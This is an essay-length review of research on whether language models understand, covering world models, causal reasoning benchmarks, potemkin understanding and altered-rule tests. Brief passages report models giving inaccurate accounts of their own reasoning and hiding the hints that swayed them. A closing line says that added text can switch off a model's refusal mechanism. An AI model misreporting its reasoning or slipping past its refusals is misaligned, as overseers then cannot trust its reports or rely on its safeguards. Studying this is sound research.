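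Another case is Niels Bohr's 1913 theory of the atom. Bohr proposed that electrons can occupy only certain orbits, and that an atom emits light when an electron jumps from an outer orbit to an inner one. The energy released determines the light's color. In hydrogen, a jump from the third orbit to the second releases about 1.9 electronvolts, which produces red light. Bohr restricted the orbits to explain why atoms emit light only at sharply separated frequencies, when the physics of the time predicted a continuous spread. Gupta and Pruthi follow the philosopher Karl Popper in holding that someone who doesn't know about this problem will not understand the theory as a solution to it. An AI system might simulate the jumps perfectly without grasping what the theory was meant to explain.

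The Bohr case is less convincing than the dominoes. Understanding a theory as the solution to a problem requires knowing the problem, but that is only one way to understand a theory. A student who can calculate the colors of hydrogen's light understands a good deal of Bohr's theory, even if she doesn't know why he proposed it. Understanding the theory also differs from understanding atoms, since physicists have abandoned Bohr's orbits. Gupta and Pruthi acknowledge that they chose their cases to show the limits of world models, and that other views of understanding might fit world models better.

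A defender of world models could reply that "641 is prime" can itself be a state in the model, linked to the states of the dominoes. Gupta and Pruthi answer that this makes the idea too vague to test. If a state can stand for any abstraction, a defender can explain every failure of understanding by saying the world model lacked some state. They also consider the reply circular, because it explains understanding by building it into the states.

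Their answer challenges the general claim that to understand is to have some world model or other, but not a claim about a particular system. Researchers could look inside a network that predicts the dominoes for a state that marks the input as prime, switch that state, and check whether the network now expects the divisor stretch to fall. The network could fail this test, but if it passed, it would have a better grasp of the machine than a network that only tracked dominoes. Both networks would have world models, so the improvement would come from representing the right fact.

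### Why resemblance is cheap

Researchers have to match a network's internal states with numbers or streets before they can say that it represents primality or a street map. Some such matching is nearly always available. For example, six coffee cups can be a perfect map of six towns if we assign a cup to each town and call two cups "linked" whenever a road joins their towns. But the cups carry no information about the towns, because we had to look at the roads first to decide which cups were linked.

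Interventions do not solve this problem if the matching can be as complicated as we like. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved that, under fairly mild assumptions, any neural network can be matched to any algorithm so that it appears to carry out that algorithm, even under intervention. They also tested language models with random weights, which had learned nothing. The task was to complete sentences such as "Ana and Ben had lunch, and Ben gave the bill to", where the answer is "Ana". With a flexible enough matching, the random models scored 100% on the intervention test.

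The problem does not arise if researchers allow only linear matchings, which are based on weighted sums of a network's activity. The clearest interventions on Othello-GPT and the taxi network added or removed single vectors, so the problem does not undermine them. Sutter and colleagues also found that simpler matchings were enough once a model had trained for longer, which suggests that the simplicity of a matching is evidence of what the model has learned.

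In *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) compare this difficulty to older arguments by Hilary Putnam and John Searle that, on a loose enough definition, almost any physical object carries out almost any computation. They propose that a matching explains a system's behavior well only if it helps predict what the system will do in new cases. Suppose a child sees two different shapes and two different faces, and correctly says that the relation is the same in both pairs. If she did this by judging each pair as same or different and then comparing the judgments, she should also succeed when arrows replace the faces. A matching tailored to shapes and faces would give no reason to expect this.

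Many philosophers add that the system itself must use the resemblance. Williams (2025), in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, divides this requirement into two parts. First, the system's processing must respond to the internal pattern. If the neurons in someone's brain happened to differ in hue in a way that mirrored her surroundings, the hues would represent nothing, because no process in the brain responds to them. Second, the resemblance must help the system succeed. Distances between states in a frog's brain might match the distances between asteroids in a distant galaxy by chance, but that would not help the frog catch flies.

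This makes representation depend on what counts as success. Williams imagines that Poland moves its capital from Warsaw to Kraków and few people hear about it at first. A model that still answers "Warsaw" correctly predicts what most people would write, but its answer is false. Like Mollo and Millière, Williams thinks a model's training determines which standard applies. Pretraining rewards likely text, while human ratings can reward true answers.

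Researchers could test whether a model relies on the structure of the world or the structure of text by using cases where the two differ. For example, people may mention Australia with Sydney more often than with Canberra, its capital. Williams suggests adjusting a model's internal states to match the real capitals more closely, then adjusting them to match the patterns in text, and seeing which change helps the model more. He describes a partial test from 2023, in which Chen, Gan and others shifted two models' internal states for a city away from its true coordinates. The models became worse at naming the city's country. This is evidence that the models used information about location, but the researchers did not also change how closely the internal states matched patterns in text and compare the effects.

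### Using a map and making one

Even when a representation is clearly being used, we should ask what is using it. The training process built Othello-GPT's internal board from lists of moves, while the trained network uses that board to predict moves. In *Map Users and Mapmakers*, Wu argues that we should treat these as separate achievements.

Wu accepts that a network's representations can have real content and guide what it does. He also accepts that we can credit a system with abilities nobody has tested, if we know how it works. For example, an accurate map and a sound search method are enough to find routes that nobody has asked for. But as his two systems with the same map showed, using a map is no guarantee of being able to make one. Wu draws several such lines:

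| What the evidence establishes | What needs further evidence |
|---|---|
| Recognizing something across different presentations | Learning to recognize new things from fresh evidence |
| Applying a rule or map, even to new cases | Discovering the rule or map |
| Learning rules from complete descriptions | Learning them from examples |
| Learning rules from examples that settle the answer | Choosing which examples to ask for |
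| Remembering across certain interruptions | Remembering for longer or in other conditions |

To show the difference between learning from a description and learning from examples, Wu imagines devices that may or may not have a trigger, a gate, a shield and a charge. Someone tells a system that a device belongs to a certain category if it has a charge and either a trigger or a gate. The system could classify all 16 possible devices correctly and still be unable to work out the rule from labeled examples, even if the examples ruled out every alternative. Similarly, a chatbot that plays a new game well after reading its rules has learned something, but it has not shown that it could work out the rules by watching people play.

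Credit may also belong to a larger system that includes the model. In some puzzle-solving systems, a language model proposes many possible rules, and other software checks them against the examples. Wu credits the whole system with finding the rule, because success alone does not show that the model could have found it by itself.

On this account, Ng's conclusion is justified if he means that Othello-GPT represents the board and uses that representation to predict moves, but not if "understanding the world" includes the ability to learn other games. Wu does not require that ability for having concepts, and people understand many things they could never have discovered. A model that cannot make new maps could therefore still understand what its present map covers. Adding primality to a model's representations might answer Gupta and Pruthi's objection, but it would not show that the model could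 have arrived at the idea on its own.

### Fit for a purpose

People usually assume that a good world model is an accurate one. On a realist view, the world has a single true structure, and better models come closer to it. The Platonic Representation Hypothesis uses this view to explain why networks with different designs and training develop similar representations. *The Umwelt Representation Hypothesis* (Bosch, Sommers and colleagues, 2026) favors a pragmatist view, on which a world model is good if it captures what matters for a system's goals. A hunting tiger needs to know where its prey is and how to catch it, but not the position of every particle.

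In biology, an animal's "Umwelt" is the world as that animal senses it and acts in it. Bees can see ultraviolet patterns on flowers but cannot see red. A bat's world model overlaps with a bee's where the two animals face similar demands and differs elsewhere. Bosch and colleagues consider neither model more correct. They suggest that artificial networks resemble human brains partly because people took the photographs and named the categories used in training.

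This view makes the domino case look less one-sided, because someone repairing the machine needs to know which domino failed to knock over the next, while someone who wants to know its answer needs to know about primes. The taxi network gives similar features to intersections with the same legal turns, which also looks sensible in a tool for choosing turns, though it would be a distortion in a model meant to mirror Manhattan.

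But a useful model can be false. A sailor can navigate by treating the stars as points on a sphere that turns around the earth. She understands how to find her position, but if this is all she knows about the sky, she doesn't understand the solar system. A pragmatist can reply that explaining how planets move is a different purpose, which the sailor's model serves badly. That reply is harder to apply to a language model, because people disagree about what a language model's purpose is. If its purpose is to predict what people write, then a world model that includes their myths is better than one without them. Such a world model could be excellent by that standard and still give the system a poor understanding of what people write about.

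### Could a system understand without a world model?

The roboticist Rodney Brooks argued in 1991 that intelligent behavior does not need an internal model, because the world is its own best model. A robot can check whether a door is open by looking at it. But Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) proved in *General agents contain world models* that an agent must have an internal model if it reliably achieves many different multi-step goals.

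They consider an environment with a finite number of states, all visible to the agent. P is the true probability that a certain action in a certain state leads to a certain next state. The agent can pursue goals with up to n steps, and its success rate on each is at least 1 − δ times the best possible rate. From its choices alone, an observer can then estimate P with an error of at most

√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

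If P is 0.5 and the agent is as good as possible (δ = 0), the error is at most 0.1 for goals of up to 51 steps and 0.05 for goals of up to 201. The proof works by giving the agent a choice between two goals and seeing which it pursues. In a simplified example, a robot can try to make a door open on either more than 30 of 100 button presses or at most 30. If we vary the number 30 and note where the robot changes its choice, we can estimate how likely the button is to open the door.

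Richens and colleagues also trained agents in a random environment with 20 states. The estimates became more accurate as the agents learned to handle longer goals, although every agent failed completely at some goals. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the result to agents that cannot see everything around them. However, Richens and colleagues proved that nothing useful about P can be inferred from the choices of agents that aim only at the immediate result of their next action.

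As Richens and colleagues acknowledge, the theorem shows that an agent's choices contain information about its environment, not that the agent uses a world model to make them. A table listing the best action for every situation and goal would satisfy the theorem without predicting or planning anything. Geiger and colleagues similarly warn that earlier theorems of this type do not show that an agent represents anything. The theorem is also about achieving goals, which understanding does not always require. Someone can understand why it rains without being able to do anything about it.

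A large collection of heuristics could also satisfy the theorem, so proving that an agent's behavior contains this information does not rule them out. Whether they could amount to understanding depends on how they work together. A farmer might know hundreds of rules about soils, seasons and weather but have no general account of how plants grow. If she can combine her rules sensibly in a year unlike any she has seen, it would be hard to deny that she understands farming. If each rule works only in conditions similar to those she learned it in, she may get good harvests in most years without understanding much.

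Some subjects, such as arithmetic, have no changing states to track, because numbers do not change, have no location and cause nothing. A person can understand what a prime number is without simulating anything, so world models in Gupta and Pruthi's sense are not necessary for all understanding. Under Millière and Buckner's broader definition, an internal representation that preserves how numbers are related and guides someone's answers would also be a world model. This makes it much more plausible that all understanding requires a world model, but the claim then adds little to Kvanvig's view that understanding a subject means grasping how its facts are connected.

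## Can models explain why, and say what would have happened otherwise?

Kvanvig's view does not include a test for whether someone has grasped a connection, but one test is to ask her to explain it. For the philosopher Michael Strevens, explanation is also a requirement for understanding. Wei quotes his slogan "No understanding without explanation", which means that someone who understands why a house burned down must have grasped a correct explanation of the fire. Woodward focuses on which questions she can then answer, such as whether the house would have burned down if the wiring had been sound, or if someone had switched off the electricity that night.

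Alison Hills treats understanding why something is so as a set of abilities, which Queloz and Beckmann describe as mastery of the relationship between a fact and the reasons for it. Suppose the house burned down because a wire had damaged insulation. On Hills's list, someone who understands this can:

1. follow another person's explanation of the fire,
2. explain the fire in her own words,
3. conclude from the damaged insulation that a fire was likely,
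4. give the damaged insulation as the reason when she hears about the fire,
5. draw the right conclusion in a similar case, such as a frayed cable in a barn,
6. give the right reason in a similar case.

Peter Lipton argued that people can understand without being able to explain. Someone who watches a clockwork model of the solar system may understand why Mars appears to move backward in the sky when the earth overtakes it, even if she can't put this into words. She could still pass Woodward's test by showing on the model what would happen if the earth moved more slowly. If Lipton is right, a poor explanation is weak evidence that someone doesn't understand. Language models raise the opposite worry, because they have learned from so many explanations that they might produce a good one without having the other abilities on Hills's list.

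### Seeing, doing and imagining

The computer scientist Judea Pearl distinguishes three levels of causal question, which he calls seeing, doing and imagining. An invented hospital shows how they differ. Half of its patients have a mild form of a disease and half have a severe form. Doctors treat 20% of the mild cases and 80% of the severe ones, and apart from severity, nothing that affects recovery influences whom they treat. For 1,000 patients, the results are:

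| Patients | Recovered with treatment | Recovered without treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Mild | 90 of 100 (0.90) | 320 of 400 (0.80) |
| Severe | 200 of 400 (0.50) | 30 of 100 (0.30) |
| All | 290 of 500 (0.58) | 350 of 500 (0.70) |

Seeing means predicting from what we observe. If we know only that a patient received the treatment, we should give her a 0.58 chance of recovery, compared with 0.70 for a patient who did not receive it. These are good predictions, but they make the treatment look harmful.

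Doing means working out what would happen if we changed something. Treated patients do worse here because most of them were severely ill to begin with. To find out what would happen if the hospital treated everyone, which Pearl writes as "do(treat)", we take the recovery rate for each form of the disease and weight it by that form's share of all patients, instead of its share of treated patients:

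P(recovery | do(treat)) = 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.70

P(recovery | do(not treat)) = 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.55

So the treatment raises the recovery rate by 15 percentage points.

The table alone does not justify this calculation. Suppose instead that doctors chose whom to treat by tossing a coin, and that "mild" and "severe" describe the patients a week later. The same numbers would then mean that the disease became severe in 80% of treated patients and only 20% of the others. The right comparison would be 0.58 with 0.70, and the treatment really would be harmful. Zečević, Willig and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Parrots*, cite a theorem showing that observations cannot settle causal questions without causal assumptions.

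Imagining means asking what would have happened to the same people if something had been different. We can answer some of these questions from the table. The hospital treated 100 mild and 400 severe cases. Without treatment, we would expect 80 of the mild cases and 120 of the severe ones to have recovered, a recovery rate of 0.40 instead of 0.58.

Suppose a severely ill woman received the treatment and recovered, and we want to know the chance that she needed it to recover. Of every 100 patients like her, 50 recover if treated and 30 if untreated. If the treatment never harms anyone, those 30 are among the 50, so the chance is 20 out of 50, or 40%. If it instead prevents those 30 from recovering and saves 50 others, the chance is 100%. Even a perfect trial could not show which is true, because nobody can both receive the treatment and go without it. Someone who understands the example should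 therefore answer "between 40% and 100%" or say what else they would have to assume to be more precise.

### Do models only repeat causal facts?

People often state causes in writing, so a language model does not have to work them out from tables like this one. Zečević and colleagues illustrate this with altitude and temperature. A scientist could measure both in many places and infer that greater altitude causes lower temperatures, but a model can get the same fact from Wikipedia. They suggest that only learning from measurements should be called "understanding". They conjecture that a model answers a causal question correctly only because its training text contained the fact and repeating it reduced the training error. They call such models "causal parrots".

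It would be almost impossible to check this conjecture against everything a model has read, but their own tests already count against a literal version of it. They asked models questions of the form "If A causes B and B causes C, does A cause C?", sometimes replacing the letters with invented things such as "Quab" and "Blaong". GPT-4 answered all six questions about invented things correctly, although it could not have read beforehand what a Quab causes. It had to apply a general, though very simple, pattern of inference to the statements in the question.

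Learning a cause from text is also not a sign of poor understanding. Someone who has only read that it gets colder higher up can still decide to pack a coat for a hike nobody has described to her. Most of us learned about gravity and germs from other people too. Being able to use a causal fact in new cases, as Hills requires, matters more than how someone learned it.

Kıcıman, Ness and colleagues reported better results in *Causal Reasoning and Large Language Models* (2023). GPT-4 identified the cause in 97% of pairs such as altitude and temperature, and scored 92% on a test of what would have happened in short everyday situations if a detail had been different. But it identified causes from the names of the variables, without any measurements, so the first result would be expected if models had learned common causal facts from text. In *Understanding Causality with Large Language Models*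 (2023), Zhang, Bauer and colleagues took a middle position. They thought models could act as "combined domain experts" when answering causal questions but could not yet discover new causal knowledge. In a 2024 test described in *Why LLMs Fail at Causal Discovery and How Interventional Agents Escape* (2026), the best models of the time did much worse on causal questions drawn from recent news, which supports that caution.

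### Tests on new problems

To prevent models from recalling the answers, researchers now use programs that generate new questions. CLadder, a widely used generator from 2023, covers all three of Pearl's levels. Reasoning models regularly score over 90% on its questions, but *Evaluating Causal Reasoning in LLMs* (Clarke, Karn and colleagues, 2026) found that these scores are poor evidence of causal reasoning. Deleting the description of what causes what, along with the background conditions, lowered the scores of five leading models by only 0.6 to 4.2 percentage points. A model reasoning about causes should have needed that description, because the same numbers can support opposite conclusions when the causes differ, as the hospital example showed.

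CLadder's questions contain patterns that give away the answers. Many questions about the effect of a treatment can be answered by comparing the first two probabilities and checking whether the question asks about an increase or a decrease. This shortcut would fail on the hospital's overall recovery rates, 0.70 without treatment and 0.58 with it. Clarke and colleagues trained a random forest, a simple statistical classifier, on superficial features of the questions, and it scored 87%. Four language models that had probably never seen CLadder scored 52% to 64%, but all exceeded 94% after training on 16,000 examples. Models that did well on CLadder did no better than chance on a similar test called CounterBench. Clarke and colleagues suspect that newer models were trained on published CLadder questions, though they can't confirm this without the training data.

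A test with more varied problems provides better evidence. *CausalDS* (Leban, Saarinen and Sun, 2026) generates new causal structures, each with a matching story and a table of data. In one story, soil that absorbs water easily makes farmers more likely to irrigate and also reduces erosion, but nobody has measured the soil. A model has to work out what the data can show, often by writing and running programs. When the data can't settle the question, the only correct answer is that they can't.

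On the tasks with a right or wrong answer, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra passed 96.1%, compared with 81.0% for the older GPT-5.5 and 81.4% for Claude Opus 4.8. There were only about 34 such tasks, each attempted three times, so small differences mean little, but the improvement from 81% to 96% is large. Leban and colleagues also changed the stories and variable names while keeping the structures the same, and the results were stable. No text could have contained the answers to these problems, so this is strong evidence against the claim that models only repeat causal facts. A model may still have learned its methods from textbooks, but so has a student who applies them to new data. A useful further test would be to delete the causal descriptions here too, to check for shortcuts like those in CLadder.

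Models do less well when a question doesn't specify the relevant causes. Wang, Du and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of What If*, collected 220 open-ended questions, such as what would have happened if smartphones had never become widespread. Such questions have no single correct answer, so the researchers used GPT-5.4 to judge whether each answer stuck to the premise, covered the important mechanisms and clearly stated how one event would lead to the next. GPT-5.5 scored highest, with 64.6 out of 100, followed by Claude Opus 4.7 with 59.1. Common faults included leaving out causal steps and describing the real world instead of the imagined one.

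Half of each score measures whether an answer spells out its causal links, not whether those links are true, so the scores don't mean that GPT-5.5 was wrong about a third of the time. A short answer by a good historian might lose points for leaving out steps. The judge also came from the same company as the winner. Still, these questions are closer to the kind Woodward has in mind than calculations with given probabilities are, because a model has to work out for itself what would change and what would stay the same.

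### Defining a concept and using it

We usually trust that a person who gives a good definition of a haiku will recognize one. Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) explain in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* that this works because people misunderstand concepts in a small number of predictable ways. Someone who thinks the middle line of a haiku has eight syllables instead of seven will make the same mistake in her definition and in every poem, so a few well-chosen questions are enough to tell whether she understands. If models misunderstand in other ways, they can answer the same questions correctly without understanding. Mancoridis and colleagues call this "potemkin understanding", after the fake villages supposedly built to impress visitors.

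"Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models" tested seven models on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology. The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2% of the time. But when a model had defined a concept correctly, it still failed 40% of the time to produce an example that met given conditions, and just as often to edit one as instructed. For example, GPT-4o correctly explained an ABAB rhyme scheme, failed to write lines that followed it, and then recognized that its lines didn't rhyme.

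Mancoridis and colleagues report a failure rate of 0.55 for classifying examples, but they doubled the error rate so that guessing would score 1. The models were wrong about 27% of the time. *Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper*, a post on the forum LessWrong, objects that doubling makes the results look worse, and that people, such as students who have memorized a formula, can often define concepts they can't apply. The second objection is more serious, because Mancoridis and colleagues claim that people would not fail in this way but support the claim with examples of the models' mistakes, not people's scores on the same tasks. The experiment shows that a model's correct definition is weak evidence that it can use the concept, but not how much weaker that evidence is than it would be for a person.

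Models trained to reason were more consistent, but not always more accurate. Mancoridis and colleagues asked models to produce an example or a non-example of a concept, then asked them in a separate conversation whether what they had produced was an example. GPT-4o contradicted itself about 32% of the time, while the reasoning models o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1 did so only about 2% of the time. But DeepSeek-R1 misclassified about 24% of the examples and failed 52% of the editing tasks, tying for the worst result. A model can be consistent because it applies the same wrong idea every time. These models are all old now, so the exact rates are weak evidence about current ones.

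Conversely, a model can perform a task well but analyze it poorly. In *The Thin Line Between Comprehension and Persuasion in LLMs*, de Wynter and Yuan (2026) had people debate with models. The models argued coherently and changed the minds of opponents and audiences, but they could not reliably judge the quality of the arguments in the same debates or tell whether a claim had supporting premises. This is a reason not to treat a model's skill in debate as proof that it understands how the arguments work, though many persuasive people might also do poorly on such a test.

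### Carrying the one

Lindsey and colleagues traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59, then compared this with the model's own explanation. One pathway estimated that the sum was near 92. Another used only the last digits, 6 and 9, to determine that the sum ends in 5. Together, these results led to 95. But when they asked the model how it had got the answer, it wrote that it had added 6 and 9 to get 15, carried the 1 and then added the tens. They checked that the model had used the same two pathways in this conversation.

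They attribute the mismatch to how the model learned. It learned to explain addition by imitating explanations people wrote, while training separately adjusted its weights in whatever way produced correct sums. Nothing in training ensured that the explanation would describe the method.

The model described its own method incorrectly, but it gave a good explanation of why 36 + 59 is 95. Strevens, Woodward and Hills ask whether someone can explain the fact she claims to understand, not whether she can describe what happened in her head. So this case is evidence that the model lacked insight into itself, but not that it failed to understand addition. The model also used its hidden method outside written sums. The same features for 6 and 9 helped it predict that volume 36 of a journal founded in 1960 came out in 1995, since 36 + 1959 = 1995. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced them with features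 for 9 and 9, the model predicted 1998.

People misdescribe their own reasoning too. In an experiment from the 1970s, the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson asked shoppers to choose the best of four identical pairs of stockings. The shoppers tended to choose the pair on the far right, but they said they chose it for its quality, and almost all denied that its position could have mattered. They seem to have given a reason that would usually make sense, as Haiku did. But people are better at reporting steps they took deliberately. Someone who adds 36 and 59 by carrying the one can usually tell us so, even if she has no idea how she remembered that 6 + 9 is 15.

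Reasoning models are closer to this case. If a model writes down the 15 and the carried 1 before it answers, those steps can contribute to the result, but they may leave out other influences. Chen, Benton and colleagues, in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), added hints about the answer to questions. When a hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in its written reasoning only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 39%.

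## What do errors and brittleness show?

GPT-4o could explain an ABAB rhyme scheme but failed to write lines that followed it. When a model fails at something so close to what it has just done well, many people conclude that it never understood the subject. Their argument has four steps:

1. The model solves a familiar problem.
2. It fails on a variation that is just as easy for anyone who understands the problem.
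3. An ability shows itself evenly, so a system that has it will succeed on both versions.
4. So the model doesn't understand the problem, and its first success came from memory or a shortcut.

Step 3 is rarely stated, and it isn't strictly true even of humans. *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (Millière and Rathkopf, 2024) mentions a student who knows the material but fails a test because of nerves, and a bilingual child who struggles with a vocabulary test because words from her other language interfere. Step 2 also needs checking, because a change that looks trivial to us may create a new difficulty for a model.

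### Changing one rule

*Reasoning or Reciting?* (Wu, Qiu and colleagues, 2023) changed one assumption in each of eleven tasks that models often did well. One task was adding two-digit numbers in an unusual base, such as base 9. Base 9 has only the digits 0 to 8, so when a column adds up to nine, you write 0 and carry 1. In 27 + 62, the right-hand column adds up to nine, and so does the left-hand column once you include the carried 1, so the answer is 100 instead of the base-10 answer, 89.

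To check that GPT-4 had taken in the new rule, Wu and colleagues asked it which number comes next in base 9, and it was right 90% of the time. Its accuracy on the sums was much lower:

| Base | Immediate answer | Step by step | Step by step, after 16 worked examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 82.3% | 60.2% | 99.9% |
| 9 | 23.4% | 38.6% | 88.4% |
| 10 | 100% | 98.2% | 99.9% |
| 11 | 38.4% | 56.5% | 86.9% |
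| 16 | 63.0% | 74.0% | 88.7% |

Familiarity clearly mattered, since GPT-4 did better in base 8, which programmers use, than in base 9, which is closer to base 10. The last column is harder to reconcile with the claim that GPT-4 had only memorized sums, because sixteen examples can't contain the answers to all the other sums and don't change the model's weights. GPT-4 may have learned the method from the examples, or they may have prompted it to use one it already had, but either way it could apply a method to new numbers. Wu and colleagues conclude that reasoning and reciting can coexist in one model. They suspect that people with enough time could adapt to a new base, but they didn't test anyone, and many adults would probably do badly at base 9 without paper.

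Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024), in *GSM-Symbolic*, made gentler changes to school word problems. Models became less accurate when only the numbers changed, and much less accurate when the problem also contained an irrelevant remark. If a baker sells 30 rolls in the morning and 25 in the afternoon, and five of them are slightly burnt, she has still sold 55 rolls, but a model might subtract the five. This is more worrying than a failure in base 9, because the arithmetic is familiar. A pupil might make the same mistake, though, since schoolbooks rarely mention a number that doesn't matter.

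Some later models have similar problems. *Rethinking RL Evaluation* (2025) describes two small models trained with rewards for correct answers. When the rules of a problem contradicted what the models had memorized, accuracy fell from 74.8% to 41.2% for one and from 64.2% to 36.0% for the other. Much stronger models also revert to real-world facts when asked to imagine something different. On the open-ended "what if" questions that Wang and colleagues collected, GPT-5.5 drifted from the imagined premise 14.5% of the time and DeepSeek-V4-Pro 35.5% of the time.

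Altered-rule tasks are easier in one respect than questions about what would have happened. *Executable Counterfactuals* (2025) points out that a model adding in base 9 only has to apply a rule it has been given, without inferring any hidden fact. On a set of word problems, GPT-4o scored 93.1% when it only had to work out the effect of a change, but 68.6% when it first had to infer a hidden fact from what had happened.

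### Scrambled alphabets

If a b c d becomes a b c e, then i j k l should become i j k m. In 2023, the psychologists Webb, Holyoak and Lu reported that GPT-3 solved many analogies of this kind as well as students did, or better. Lewis and Mitchell (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, then tested people and models on altered versions, including some with letters of the alphabet in a new order. For example, in an alphabet that begins x y l k w and later contains t n j r q, if x y l k becomes x y l w, then t n j r should become t n j q.

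On the simplest problems, people did about equally well with every alphabet, while the GPT models did worse when the alphabet changed. Across all alphabets, people solved 75% of these problems and GPT-4 solved 45%. Both people and the models did badly on the most complicated problems.

Lewis and Mitchell also tested GPT-4 and people on grids of digits in which the solver finds a pattern and fills in a blank. When they moved the blank from the bottom right corner to a random position, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 81% to 48%, while people's rose slightly, from 72% to 77%. GPT-4 could correctly say where the blank was in all nine positions.

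Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2024), in *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models*, attributed the poor results with scrambled alphabets to trouble with counting. To find the letter after r, a model has to locate r in an unfamiliar list, and models of the time were bad at this. When they let GPT-4 write and run programs, it used them to look up the letters' positions and solved about as many problems as people did. This is a good reason to doubt that GPT-4 was unable to draw analogies, but trouble with counting doesn't explain the errors on the grids, because moving a blank adds nothing to count. The format may have caused those errors. The answer is the next piece of text only when the blank comes last, and GPT-4 had to answer without writing out any steps.

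Newer models have largely overcome the scrambled alphabet, though not all of them. Long, Xu and Parhi (2026), in *Alphabet-Sequence Analogical Reasoning Across Large Language Models*, gave five models two sets of 600 problems, one based on neighboring letters and the other on letters two places apart:

| Model | Neighboring letters | Two places apart |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, high reasoning effort | 99.2% | 97.3% |
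| Kimi-K3 | 90.5% | 85.3% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 80.7% | 76.0% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 64.3% | 62.7% |
| GLM-5.3 | 58.7% | 29.5% |

In an earlier study, people scored 51.5% on the second set. GPT-5.4's results show that the failures of 2024 did not reflect a general limit of language models. However, Hodel and West had already published this alphabet in *Response* (2023), so the newer models may have seen it in training. Such exposure wouldn't easily explain why GLM-5.3 did so much worse than the others, but a test with a new alphabet would be more convincing.

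### The Tower of Hanoi

In *The Illusion of Thinking* (June 2025), Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple tested reasoning models such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1 on four puzzles that they could make gradually harder. One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the solver moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, using a third peg and never placing a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for n disks takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so five disks take 31 moves and eight take 255.

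On the Tower of Hanoi puzzle, Claude 3.7 Sonnet almost always succeeded with five disks and began to fail at about eight. On every puzzle tested, the models' accuracy fell to nearly zero once the puzzle became hard enough. As they approached that point, they wrote less reasoning, although they were well below their output limit. Giving them a correct algorithm didn't help. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that the models had not developed problem-solving abilities that generalize.

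Part of the evidence was faulty. In River Crossing, pairs of people have to cross a river in a small boat, and nobody may be left with someone else's partner unless their own is there. Lawsen (2025) pointed out in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* that the puzzle has no solution for six or more pairs if the boat holds three people, so the models had received zero on impossible puzzles. But Claude 3.7 Sonnet also failed with three pairs, a solvable puzzle that takes 11 moves. Shojaee and colleagues suspect that it had seen few examples of River Crossing in training.

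Lawsen attributed the Tower of Hanoi failures to the length of the answers. Some models stopped partway and wrote that the pattern continued and that they were keeping the answer short. But he estimated that the models had room to write out the moves for at least 12 disks, so the limit on output length itself can't explain failures at eight. In a few trials, he asked models for a program that would solve the puzzle with 15 disks, and they nearly always wrote a correct one. That is weak evidence of understanding, because the program is a standard textbook exercise.

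Small slips could explain much of the collapse. A solver that gets each move right 99% of the time will complete 31 moves without a mistake 73% of the time, but 255 moves only 8% of the time. Having the algorithm wouldn't prevent such slips. But a constant rate of slips doesn't explain why Claude 3.7 Sonnet made its first mistake before move 50 with twelve disks and only after move 100 with ten.

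Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, repeated two of the puzzles with Gemini 2.5 Pro. They asked for only a few moves of the Tower of Hanoi at a time, and the model still struggled at around eight disks, so the length of the answer was not the only problem. In River Crossing, it reliably got 100 pairs across in a boat for four and had little trouble with three pairs in a boat for two. It did worst with five pairs in a boat for three, which leaves very few safe moves. These models could therefore follow a simple pattern over many moves but were unreliable when one wrong move ruined the solution. All of them date from 2025 or earlier, so their breaking points are weak evidence about current models.

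### People make mistakes too

Many people would accept the argument "All trout are fish, and some fish live in ponds, so some trout live in ponds" because its conclusion is true. But the premises don't establish the conclusion, since replacing trout with tuna keeps the premises true and makes the conclusion false. Psychologists have known for decades that people judge arguments partly by whether they believe the conclusion. People also find it easier to check whether a rule has been broken when the rule is about underage drinking than when it is about letters and numbers on cards.

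Millière and Buckner describe a 2024 study in which Lampinen and colleagues found the same effects in language models. The models reasoned more accurately when logic and common belief agreed, and were less confident about problems that took people longer. If this kind of error doesn't show that people are incapable of logic, it doesn't show that models are either. But models could have picked up the bias from text that people wrote, so the similarity is not evidence that models reason as people do.

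Millière and Rathkopf argue that researchers often apply the distinction between performance and competence in only one direction. Researchers readily suspect that a model's success doesn't reflect competence, but accept its failures as evidence that it lacks competence. In one study they discuss, people did better than models at making verbs agree with subjects in sentences with several nested clauses, but the people had received instructions, training and feedback, while the models had received none. When Lampinen gave models a few examples, they did as well as people or better.

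Researchers may also dismiss a model's successful method because no person would use it. Millière and Rathkopf reply that a general method of addition is a real ability even if it is unlike ours, whereas a huge table of memorized sums is not. Someone might object that we should judge models by comparison with people, because people are the only undisputed example of thinking with language. Millière and Rathkopf agree that we can use human abilities to decide what to look for first, but deny that an ability has to work as it does in people.

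Their argument is a reason to investigate failures, not to excuse them. Somebody can always suggest that a hidden obstacle, such as counting or an awkward format, caused a failure. To support that suggestion, researchers need to remove the obstacle and see whether the model then succeeds, as Webb and colleagues did with counting.

### Why a sound procedure may not show

Queloz and Beckmann distinguish four ways a model can contain a sound procedure and still give a wrong answer. In the simplest, the procedure never becomes active. For example, adding certain text to a dangerous request can stop a model from activating the mechanism that normally makes it refuse.

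A model may also apply a sound procedure wrongly, like the taxi network, which had an accurate map but misjudged where the taxi was.

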